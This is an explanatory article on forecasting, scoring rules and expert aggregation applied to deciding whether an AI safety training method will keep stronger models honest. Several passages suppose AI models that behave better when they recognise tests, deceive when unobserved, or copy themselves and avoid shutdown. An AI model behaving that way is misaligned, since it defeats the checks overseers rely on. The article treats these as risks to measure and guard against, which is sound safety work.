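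The colleague who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose between experiments. The overconfident colleague is more useful, and a developer could correct for the overconfidence if they knew about it.

### Why honesty pays

Suppose the author privately thinks an experiment has a 70% chance of success. If they state a probability p, their expected Brier score is 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest when p is 0.7. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 50% or 90% gives 0.25.

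A scoring rule is called *proper* if people get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Some natural alternatives are not proper. If the score were the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with lower scores being better, an author who is 70% confident would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, and so would have a reason to exaggerate.

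A proper score encourages honesty only in people who want a good average score. If a prize goes only to the top scorer, a mediocre forecaster may have a better chance of winning by making extreme predictions and hoping to get lucky. The researcher who proposed the training method may also care more about getting it funded than about a score that arrives a year later.

The logarithmic score is also proper, and it penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily. Suppose a method fails after one researcher gave failure a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but the second researcher's logarithmic penalty is 50% larger. A team that predicts rare failures should therefore record both Brier and logarithmic scores.

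### What makes forecasters more accurate

The Good Judgment Project, a research team, won the intelligence forecasting tournament from which Friedman and colleagues took their data. Its volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. It paid them for taking part, regardless of their accuracy, and displayed the best scores on leaderboards.

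*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen et al., 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved people's Brier scores by between 6% and 12% in each of four years. The training taught them to start from how often similar events happen (the base rate), to average several estimates and to watch for common biases such as overconfidence. Chang and colleagues illustrate the use of base rates with the American claim in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Only about 13% of all countries, and 17% of those in the Middle East, had such weapons. These base rates don't show that the claim was wrong, but they found no record that analysts had considered them.

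The next table shows average scores in the tournament's second year for predictions made at different times while a question was open. The project used the original Brier score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". Its scores are therefore twice as large as those from the common version, which squares the error for only one outcome, and always saying 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.50.

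| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teams did better than individuals throughout, and members who commented more tended to be more accurate. However, team members were also taught how to work together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that teaching from the effect of talking. The raw scores also depend partly on which questions people chose to answer. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) estimates that training and collaboration each improved accuracy by roughly 10%.

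After the first year, the project grouped its superforecasters into teams. Some experts whom Tetlock and colleagues consulted expected them to fall back towards the average once their luck ran out, but they didn't. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which examined 743 participants, also found that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time. Effort probably helped too, as superforecasters made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

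Frequent updating matters because early certainty is often wrong. When people said 100% during the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. An author who was certain about the training method in January should therefore revisit that estimate in March.

It is less clear how much feedback helps. Chang and colleagues cite several smaller studies in which feedback improved both calibration and resolution. Everyone in the tournament could see their scores, so there was no comparison group without feedback. But people who had already forecast and seen their scores for a year or more were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and people may learn little about their mistakes from a score that arrives months later. If so, a safety team that only tracks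 its scores shouldn't expect to improve much, and would do better to add an hour of training.

### What researchers can already score

Predictions about next month's benchmark results are easy to score, but the most important claims are not. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives the example of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which is hard to turn into a task with a score anyone can check. Evidence of how well people judge such claims has to come from similar kinds of judgment.

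One similar task is predicting whether a published finding will replicate, meaning that researchers who repeat the study will get the same result. In 2014 Tetlock and colleagues proposed comparing experts' predictions with those of statistical models that use facts such as sample size, and suspected that the models would be more accurate. The repliCATS project has since asked groups to use a version of IDEA to judge published claims, and in replication markets people bet on which findings will replicate.

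The training method's author faces a similar question, since the method worked once and might not work again. But researchers who replicate a study try to keep the conditions the same, while a developer will use the method on a different and probably more capable model. Someone could be excellent at spotting lucky results and still be unable to predict which real results will carry over to a stronger model.

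#### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasts about AI itself are a closer comparison. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, also asked its 169 experts and superforecasters about events in the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

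Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

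If treated as yes-or-no predictions, these forecasts would get average Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But faster progress than people expected would affect all four outcomes, so the errors are more like one large mistake than four separate ones. The same people were too optimistic about green technology. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

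Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one assuming nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A researcher's score therefore means little without a simple rule to compare it with. If 90% of a laboratory's experiments succeed, someone who says 90% every time will get a good Brier score without knowing anything else about the experiments.

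#### Judging safety proposals

*TASTE* comes closest to testing the judgment a funder needs. For this test, Baig and colleagues collected researchers' preferences between safety proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, before and after discussing them in pairs.

At first, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, about as often as chance. Discussion alone didn't help, as agreement afterwards was 49% across all confidence levels. It reached 68% only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, and rose further when the two scores were also at least two points apart. This filtering brought the estimated agreement on the final 92 pairs to 77%.

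In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Better-informed readers could resolve the first two kinds of disagreement in an afternoon, but the third often requires an experiment.

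Language models did worse than the researchers. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Most others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to chance, although those two were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues put the uncertainty for each model at about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. On pairs of proposals that answered different research questions, Fable 5's agreement rose to 69%. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to give too much weight to how well each one answered it.

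*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, not success, so whichever of two proposals the researchers preferred counts as the right answer, even if both would fail. A model that matched the researchers perfectly would have learned to predict their brief first impressions. A reader of Baig and colleagues estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The schedule supports this estimate, since it allowed 150 minutes for every 15 proposals.

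Other tests use different substitutes for success. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes a benchmark that ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations, but a safety method can attract many citations because people keep finding flaws in it. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' taste in experiments with human experts', but someone can have good taste in experiments without knowing whether a safety method will work on a stronger model.

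Safety researchers could gather better evidence with little effort. Before publishing a result, a researcher could describe the experiment to twenty colleagues and ask each for the probability that the method worked. The outcome is already known, so the predictions can be checked immediately, and they would show whether experts can foresee the results of safety experiments at all.

### From near questions to far ones

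A developer could accept all of these scores and still doubt that they are relevant to much stronger models. Predicting next month's benchmark result mostly requires knowing how the training works and how noisy the benchmark is, while predicting whether a far more capable model will stay honest requires knowing how it will behave when it can recognise tests and gain from deception. The author might have an excellent record because today's models are too weak to get around the method. In that case, each correct prediction would make the author more confident until a model was capable enough to make the method fail.

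Accuracy can fall quickly as people forecast further ahead, even over short periods. In the Good Judgment Project, untrained people who worked alone scored 0.26 in a question's last week but 0.46 in its first, where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.50. In Tetlock's earlier study of about 29,000 predictions by 284 political experts, those who strongly preferred definite answers were especially likely to overstate their accuracy on longer-range questions in their own field.

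Forecasting skill seems to carry over between subjects. The superforecasters stayed ahead for a second year on questions ranging from oil prices to military clashes, which suggests that they had good habits and not only knowledge of one subject. But no question in those two years stayed open for longer than 418 days, so the results don't show whether skill at forecasting months ahead carries over to forecasting decades ahead.

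In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 resolved near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. So a developer can't settle the argument about extinction by asking what the most accurate forecasters believe, because their estimates span much the same range as everyone else's.

Skill may still carry over to long-term questions. The study compared people's accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risk because nobody yet knows how accurate those beliefs are. The participants were also similar in accuracy, which makes any link harder to detect. More questions will be settled in 2030, and researchers should then be able to check whether people who did well over two or three years also did well over eight.

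A bad record on short-term predictions should probably count against an author more than a good record counts in their favor. If an author is 95% confident in claims that can be tested within a month, and only 70% of them come true, there is little reason to expect better calibration on claims that nobody can test for years. A good record removes this doubt, but it can't show that the author understands much stronger models.

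### A record for the training method

A research team could start a record with a shared spreadsheet. Before every planned experiment, each member privately writes down a probability for a resolvable question. Nobody can delete or change an estimate, and new ones go in a new row with a new date. The team should include every experiment, because people who choose what to predict can choose easy questions. It should also record a simple baseline for comparison, such as how often its last twenty experiments succeeded.

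A few rows might look like this:

| Claim | Author | Simple rule | When the answer is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| The improvement survives further training on a smaller model | 75% | 60% | Next month |
| The method passes the held-out test on the next flagship | 70% | 60% | By the end of 2027 |
| The method keeps much stronger models honest | 31% | None | Unknown |

The team can then score short-range and longer-range claims separately. If the author is well calibrated a month ahead but overconfident a year ahead, the developer should be even more cautious about the last row. New members could first practise with the calibration game described in Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, commissioned the game to train its own staff and then released it to the public.

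The team shouldn't read much into one result. In 2011 the Good Judgment Project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, in line with how often this had happened before, and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. Then in December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, although their reasoning may have been good.

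Even twenty results are weak evidence of how well calibrated an author is. Suppose the author gives 80% to each of twenty unrelated claims. If the author is well calibrated, about 16 should come true, but luck will often move the count by two or more. The team might call the author overconfident if 12 or fewer come true. The table shows how often 12 or fewer would come true.

| How often the author's "80%" claims really come true | Chance that 12 or fewer of 20 come true |
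|---|---|
| 80% (well calibrated) | 3% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 60% | 58% |

The rule rarely flags a well-calibrated author, but it misses more than three-quarters of authors who are overconfident by 10 points. Comparing Brier scores doesn't solve this. If twenty claims each have a 70% chance of being true, an overconfident author who says 80% for each will still score better than a colleague who correctly says 70% about 24% of the time, and the two will tie 18% of the time. To detect 10-point overconfidence four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false accusation, the team would need about 110 results.

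Those figures apply only to unrelated claims, but twenty experiments on one training method are likely to succeed or fail together, as the four AI forecasts did. If the correlation between any two outcomes is only 0.2, twenty results give the team about as much information as four unrelated ones.

Large errors at high confidence are easier to catch. If the author gives 95% to twenty unrelated claims that each have a 70% chance of being true, 16 or fewer will come true 89% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for a well-calibrated author. So a short record can reveal severe overconfidence, the kind of mistake most likely to lead a developer to remove a safeguard.

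To detect smaller errors, the team can combine its members' records, as long as the members work on different methods. Six researchers who each predict two of their own experiments a month would have 110 results in a little over nine months. These would show whether the team as a whole tends to be overconfident, although each member would have only about 18 results.

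## Combining the judgments of several experts

A developer deciding whether to rely on the training method will want to ask other researchers as well as its author. Suppose five others are asked how likely the method is to keep much stronger models honest, the claim to which the author gave 31%. They answer 2%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 90%. The developer has one decision to make, so someone must either combine the five numbers or explain why no single number is adequate.

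### Four rules and four answers

| Rule | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Mean | 30% |
| Median (the middle answer) | 20% |
| Average in log odds | 23% |
| Average in log odds, then doubled | 8% |

The last two rules use odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The logarithm of the odds is zero at 50%, negative at 10%, and positive by the same amount at 90%.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
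|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | −3.89 |
| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 20% | 0.250 | −1.39 |
| 30% | 0.429 | −0.85 |
| 90% | 9.000 | 2.20 |

The log odds add up to −6.13, so their average is −1.23. This gives odds of 0.29 and a probability of 0.29 ÷ 1.29, or 23%. Doubling the average gives log odds of −2.45, odds of 0.086 and a probability of 8%. Forecasters call this doubling *extremising* because it pushes the combined forecast away from 50%.

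A funder who requires a 25% chance of success would support the method under the mean and reject it under the other three rules. The right rule depends on what the five researchers know and how much of that knowledge they share.

If one of the five understands the problem and nobody can tell which one, each has a one in five chance of being the person to trust, so the mean of their probabilities is correct. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a similar case, in which someone who knows nothing about a subject hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. The mean is 5.5%, and the average in log odds is 3.2%. The difference can be much larger for risks. If one engineer puts the chance that a safeguard fails at 50% and another puts it at one in a million, the mean is 25% but the average in log odds is only 0.1%. A developer who can't tell which engineer is right shouldn't act on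 the 0.1% figure.

The median would stay at 20% even if the lowest answer were 0.02% or the highest were 99%. This protects the result from an expert who misread the question, but it also means that an expert with a good reason for an extreme answer has no more effect than if their answer were only slightly above or below the median.

Averaging in log odds gives answers near 0% or 100% much more influence than taking the mean of the probabilities does. If the most pessimistic researcher said 0.02% instead of 2%, the mean would hardly change, but the average in log odds would fall from 23% to 10%. This helps if the researcher knows something decisive and hurts if they are overconfident.

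The main theoretical advantage of averaging log odds is that the result is the same whether experts update on shared evidence before or after combining their answers. Suppose all five researchers see a test result that is four times as likely if the method will work as if it won't. Each of them should multiply their odds by four. Averaging log odds then gives 54% in either order, while averaging the probabilities gives 50% if they update first and 64% if they combine first.

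But averaging in log odds can give inconsistent answers when a claim has several parts. Suppose a method could succeed in two mutually exclusive ways. One researcher gives them probabilities of 49% and 1%, and another gives them 1% and 49%, so both put the total at 50%. Averaging in log odds gives each way 9%, for a total of 18%.

### When to push the answer further

Extremising makes sense when people have different evidence. Suppose two researchers both start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that lowers their estimate to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Someone who knew all of this evidence would have odds of 1 to 16, which is about 6%. Doubling the log odds of 20% gives the same answer. If both researchers had based their estimates on the same experiment, the right answer would be 20%.

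By the same logic, if all five researchers had started at 50% and had entirely separate evidence, the developer should multiply their average log odds by five, which gives 0.2%. A developer who only doubles the average is assuming that the researchers' evidence overlaps a lot but not completely.

The starting point matters as much as the overlap. If only 10% of similar methods have worked, a researcher who says 20% has found evidence for the method, and the developer should push the combined estimate away from 10% instead of 50%. Doubling the distance in log odds moves the average of 23% to 44% if the distance is measured from 10%, but to 8% if it is measured from 50%. Nobody has a reliable success rate for methods meant to control much stronger models, so the developer can't even be sure which way to push the estimate.

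Evidence from real forecasts supports this account. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports that extremising has generally improved average forecasts, but forecasts from teams of superforecasters often need little or none. Forecasts from people who rated their own expertise highly also seemed to need less. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from close collaborators need little extremising, while forecasts from very different sources need a lot.

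In large comparisons on questions that later resolved, averaging forecasts in log odds has done better than taking the mean or median of the probabilities. The evidence on extremising (multiplying the average log odds by a factor greater than 1) is mixed. Satopää and colleagues found that factors between about 1.2 and 3.9 worked best in practice, but in an analysis of Metaculus questions, extremising made the forecasts slightly worse. This may be because forecasters there can see the group's estimate before giving their own.

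Alignment researchers read many of the same papers and often know each other, so 8% is the hardest of the four answers to defend. The choice between 23% and 30% is closer. The tests favour log odds, but they used questions that resolved fairly soon, and the mean is safer if the researchers disagree because only one of them is right about how stronger models behave.

### Cooke's classical model

These four rules treat the researchers as equally good judges. In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the *classical model*, which gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. Scientists have since used it for subjects including nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

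The classical model is designed for quantities, so the organisers would have to reword the question. They could ask how many deceptive answers in 1,000 a much stronger model will give if its developer uses the method. Each researcher gives three numbers, which they think the true figure has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. They do the same for every seed question. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) recommends at least 15 seed questions, more than the eight to ten that Cooke originally suggested.

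#### The accuracy score

An expert's three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The analyst works out the share of true answers that actually fell in each interval, s₁ to s₄, and calculates how far these shares are from the expected ones. With M seed questions, the formula is:

2M × [s₁ ln(s₁ ÷ 0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂ ÷ 0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃ ÷ 0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄ ÷ 0.05)]

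The result is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The *statistical accuracy* score is the probability that an expert whose percentages were right would get a result at least this large by chance. Analysts look it up in a standard table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

| Where the true answers to ten seed questions fell | Accuracy score |
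|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

Small differences in this score mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two imaginary experts who gave the same ranges for ten questions, but one also got four middle values exactly right. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the method counts a true answer equal to the middle value as below it. A score of 0.002, however, is strong evidence of overconfidence, since six of the ten true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained nine of them.

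#### The information score

An expert could be accurate by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the span from the lowest to the highest number that any expert gave, stretches it to include the true answer if that is known, and adds 10% at each end. The *information* score measures how much more concentrated an expert's answer is than an even spread over this span. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the span that the expert's four intervals take up, the score is:

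0.05 ln(0.05 ÷ r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45 ÷ r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45 ÷ r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05 ÷ r₄)

On a span from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1, so halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score here. The true answer hardly affects this score, so an expert can get a high one just by giving a narrow range.

#### Weights and the cut-off

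The analyst averages each expert's information score over the seed questions and multiplies it by their accuracy score. The analyst then gives no weight to experts whose accuracy score is below a cut-off, and weights the others in proportion to this product. Accuracy mostly determines the weights, because accuracy scores often differ between experts by a factor of thousands, while information scores seldom differ by more than a small factor.

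Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, explains that the score needs a cut-off to be proper in the long run, so that experts do best by reporting what they believe. The theory doesn't determine the cut-off's value, so analysts try each expert's accuracy score as the cut-off and keep the one that produces the best weighted combination on the seed questions.

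Suppose the five researchers agree that "honest" means fewer than one deceptive answer in 1,000, and suppose their ranges imply the five probabilities they gave earlier. The next table uses invented scores and a cut-off of 0.05.

| Probability | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 10% | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 25% |
| 20% | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 10% |
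| 30% | 0.39 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% |

The weighted mean is 13%, but it would be 48% if the most pessimistic and most optimistic researchers swapped their scores on the seed questions. Because the result depends so heavily on these scores, the developer needs to know whether researchers who score well are also more likely to be right about stronger models.

### Does weighting beat a plain average?

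Experts differ in skill. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* reports that only 140 of 530 experts had accuracy scores above 0.05, although most panels included at least one who did. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), performance-weighted combinations beat equally weighted ones in all but one of 33 studies when both were scored on the seed questions used to set the weights. That comparison favors the weighted combinations, so a fair test has to use questions that played no part in setting the weights.

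Clemen (2008) raised this problem in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and used them to predict the missing answer. Weighting performed better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke's *Response to discussants* (2008) instead split the seed questions of 13 larger studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Weighting performed better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

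Cooke also argued that Clemen's test was biased, because removing a question takes weight from the experts who answered it well. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that lands heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads 80% and the other gives it 20%, so they deserve equal weight and together give 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favoured heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combination gives the missing tail only 32%. Removing a head instead lowers the combined probability of heads to 32%. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show how much the bias affected Clemen's results.

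Other researchers also disagreed. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for weighting in 28 studies but not in a later analysis of 40. Eggstaff and colleagues tried almost every possible way of dividing the seed questions in 62 studies and found that weighting did significantly better. Colson and Cooke then used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights in 33 newer studies, and weighting did better in 26. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 49 studies, and weighting did better in 42.

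In these tests, the winning combination is the one with the higher product of accuracy and information. On new questions, the weighted combinations were less accurate than the equally weighted ones, with average accuracy scores of 0.43 and 0.54, but they won because their ranges were much narrower. The narrower ranges suit someone who needs a precise estimate and can accept slightly worse calibration, while a developer worried about rare disasters may prefer the wider ones.

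Weighting also brought the central estimates closer to the truth, but most of the improvement came from combining the experts' full ranges instead of averaging their middle values, which is the usual shortcut. Cooke and colleagues found that the shortcut's typical error was 1.46 times as large as that of an equally weighted combination of the full ranges, and 1.65 times as large as that of a weighted one. Those figures imply that weighting reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weighting.

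Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their middle values was 533 because a few very high answers pulled it up, but the middle of their combined ranges was close to 200. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) advises against ever combining experts' single best guesses, because very large errors are so common that adding more experts can make the average worse.

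Averaging the ends of experts' ranges, as IDEA exercises often do, is also a mistake. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. The analyst should instead average the probabilities that the experts give to each possible value, which here would put half the probability near each expert's range.

Bolger and Rowe argued that nobody can measure expertise reliably enough to justify unequal weights. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replied that Bolger and Rowe had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. In their rejoinder, *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), they maintained that only experiments could settle the matter. They have a point, since most of the favourable tests come from Cooke and collaborators and use Cooke's own score.

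Cooke and colleagues have since tested whether the differences between experts are only noise. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real answers. If skill didn't matter, a real panel's average accuracy should exceed 95% of the shuffled versions in only two or three of the 49 studies. It did in 20, which is good evidence that experts differ in skill on the seed questions.

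In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied the classical model to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and found that weighting could improve the results but wasn't guaranteed to. They think the model is mainly useful for checking which combination performs best, even when that is equal weighting.

### Seed questions for rival schools

Alignment researchers would probably argue about the seed questions before the weights. Some learn mainly from experiments on current models, while others expect stronger models to behave so differently that these experiments reveal little about them. If every seed question asks about next month's benchmarks, the experimenters will probably score higher, and the others will reasonably object that the test assumes that predicting current models well means predicting stronger ones well, which they dispute.

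The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of experts. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) examined a panel of 20 experts who answered 16 seed questions about ice sheets. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true answers fell within the experts' ranges, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. The weights given to experts were also unstable. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated them leaving out every possible set of three questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight ranged from no weight to all of it.

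Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that ask for predictions in the same field, and treat questions about past results in a neighbouring field as a last resort. They describe a study of a parasite in an oyster species for which no data existed. The organisers asked seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. Organisers studying alignment could similarly use unpublished results about methods that developers moved from one generation of models to the next. For instance, they could ask, "This method removed 80% of deceptive answers in the older model. What percentage did it remove in the newer one?" Such questions at least test whether someone can predict how a method will carry over to a stronger model.

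Each school could propose half of the questions, and the other school could reject any whose answers the proposers might already know. Everyone should accept the final list before seeing the answers. The analyst could then calculate the weights separately from each half. If the same researchers do well on both halves, it is reasonable to give them more weight. If each school does better on the questions it proposed, the organisers should use equal weights and report what happened.

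Even a fair list of questions can't include tests on a model much more capable than any that exists, so someone who expects methods to fail only on such models could do badly on every question and still be right.

### When one number misleads

Four of the five researchers think the method will probably fail, and one, who answered 90%, is almost sure it will work. Their mean of 30% suggests mild pessimism, a view only one of them holds. Without the 90% answer, the mean would be about 16%. A developer who hears only "30%" won't know that there is a specific disagreement to investigate.

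The four pessimists may also have less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose they all lowered their estimates after hearing the same talk about two similar methods that failed. If their views depend entirely on that talk, they are closer to one opinion than four. Treating them as one expert, with their average estimate of about 16%, and averaging that with the optimist's estimate would give 53%. Discussion rounds can also make experts' estimates depend on each other, so analysts should keep the estimates people gave beforehand.

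Experts' errors are often related even when they answer separately. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed 40 panels with 698 experts and compared where the true answers fell in each expert's range. The average correlation between experts was 0.39. If the five researchers' errors were related that closely, their average would be about as informative as the average of two independent researchers. Cooke also found that agreement among experts didn't predict how well a panel would do, so agreement is reassuring only if there is some other reason to think the group is right.

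The way a panel is selected can bias every answer in the same direction, and no averaging rule will remove that bias. Suppose ten researchers consider working on a proposed method. Three give it an 80% chance of success and join the project, while seven give it 20% and choose something else. A panel of people who work on the method will report 80%, although the average among everyone who considered it was 38%. The three may have learned a lot since joining, so the organisers should ask them as well as some of the seven.

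The developer's employees may know more about its models than anyone else, but they may also want the product to launch. Seed questions don't reveal this kind of bias, because nobody's job depends on the answers. It is better to report the combined estimate with and without the employees' estimates than to subtract a few points from them, because organisers would have no good way to choose how many.

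### What to publish instead

The developer should publish every estimate, with each person's reasons and connections to the method. It should also look for a smaller question that explains why the estimates differ. In the running example, the researchers might disagree mostly about whether the improvement will last when a model has good reason to think nobody is checking its answers. The developer could test this on its next flagship model.

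Each researcher gives the probability that the improvement will survive this test, and says what they would then believe about much stronger models.

| Estimate | Connection | Main reason | Chance it survives | Estimate if it does | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | Capable models will find new ways to deceive | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| 10% | Works on a rival method | Two similar methods failed | 15% | 50% | 3% |
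| 20% | None | Results come only from small models | 30% | 60% | 3% |
| 30% | Former colleague of the author | Good results, but few attempts to break it | 45% | 60% | 5% |
| 90% | Works for the developer | Training seems to change the model's aims | 95% | 94% | 15% |

In each row, the last two estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, average out to the first.

The table is much more useful than "30%". If the improvement disappears, all five researchers will be at 15% or below, and the developer will have a clear answer. If the improvement survives, the most pessimistic and most optimistic researchers will still be 74 points apart, because the pessimist also expects stronger models to find new ways to deceive. The developer would then need to look for another question about whether stronger models will do so.

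In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find questions whose answers could bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk involved 22 people, some concerned about the risk and others sceptical. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answers to the best questions would barely have narrowed the gap between the two groups, and neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

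Their task was very hard, because whether a catastrophe happens by 2100 depends on politics, economics and many technologies, as well as any one finding. A dispute about a training method is narrower, and its participants can often run an experiment. If no affordable experiment would change either camp's estimate by more than a percentage point or two, the developer should decide whether it could accept the consequences if the pessimists are right.

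## Confidence in arguments with many steps

The five researchers in the last example all judged one claim. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe to release has to combine judgments about several claims, even if one person makes all of them. Suppose the author of the training method argues that the released model will rarely deceive its users. The argument has four steps:

| Step | Author's probability | Doubt |
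|---|---|---|
| The held-out test covers the kinds of deception that matter | 90% | 10% |
| The model doesn't behave better because it recognises the test | 80% | 20% |
| The improvement survives later training | 85% | 15% |
| People use the model in the conditions that the test covered | 95% | 5% |

If the steps are independent, learning that one of them holds doesn't change the probability of the others. The *product rule* then gives the chance that all four hold:

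0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.58

Each step looks likely, but the whole argument is only slightly more likely to hold than to fail.

The *sum of doubts* is a more cautious calculation. The four doubts add up to 50%, so the chance that at least one step fails is at most 50%, and the chance that all four hold is at least 50%. The sum can overstate the chance of failure, because it counts cases where two steps fail together more than once, but it can't understate it. The author can use this method without knowing how the steps are related.

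The 58% is the chance that this particular argument succeeds. Neither figure is quite the probability that the model is honest, because the model might be honest even if the test was poor.

### Why seven steps need 99.3% each

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Steve Barrett and colleagues, February 2025) applies both rules to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so this part of the case relies on a quick response. The developer claims that it would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down.

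The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety arguments that Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. Users first check that the conclusion follows from the evidence. They then look for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt part of the argument, and finally decide whether they can accept the doubts that remain. They assign a numerical confidence only to arguments that pass the logical check.

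The cyber argument has seven components. Each of its three stages needs good evidence and a supporting assumption, such as that a rehearsed shutdown resembles a real one. The seventh component is that no time passes between the stages. With invented probabilities of 60% to 90% for the components, the product rule gave 17% confidence in the whole argument. The doubts added up to 150%, so the sum of doubts gave no lower bound above zero.

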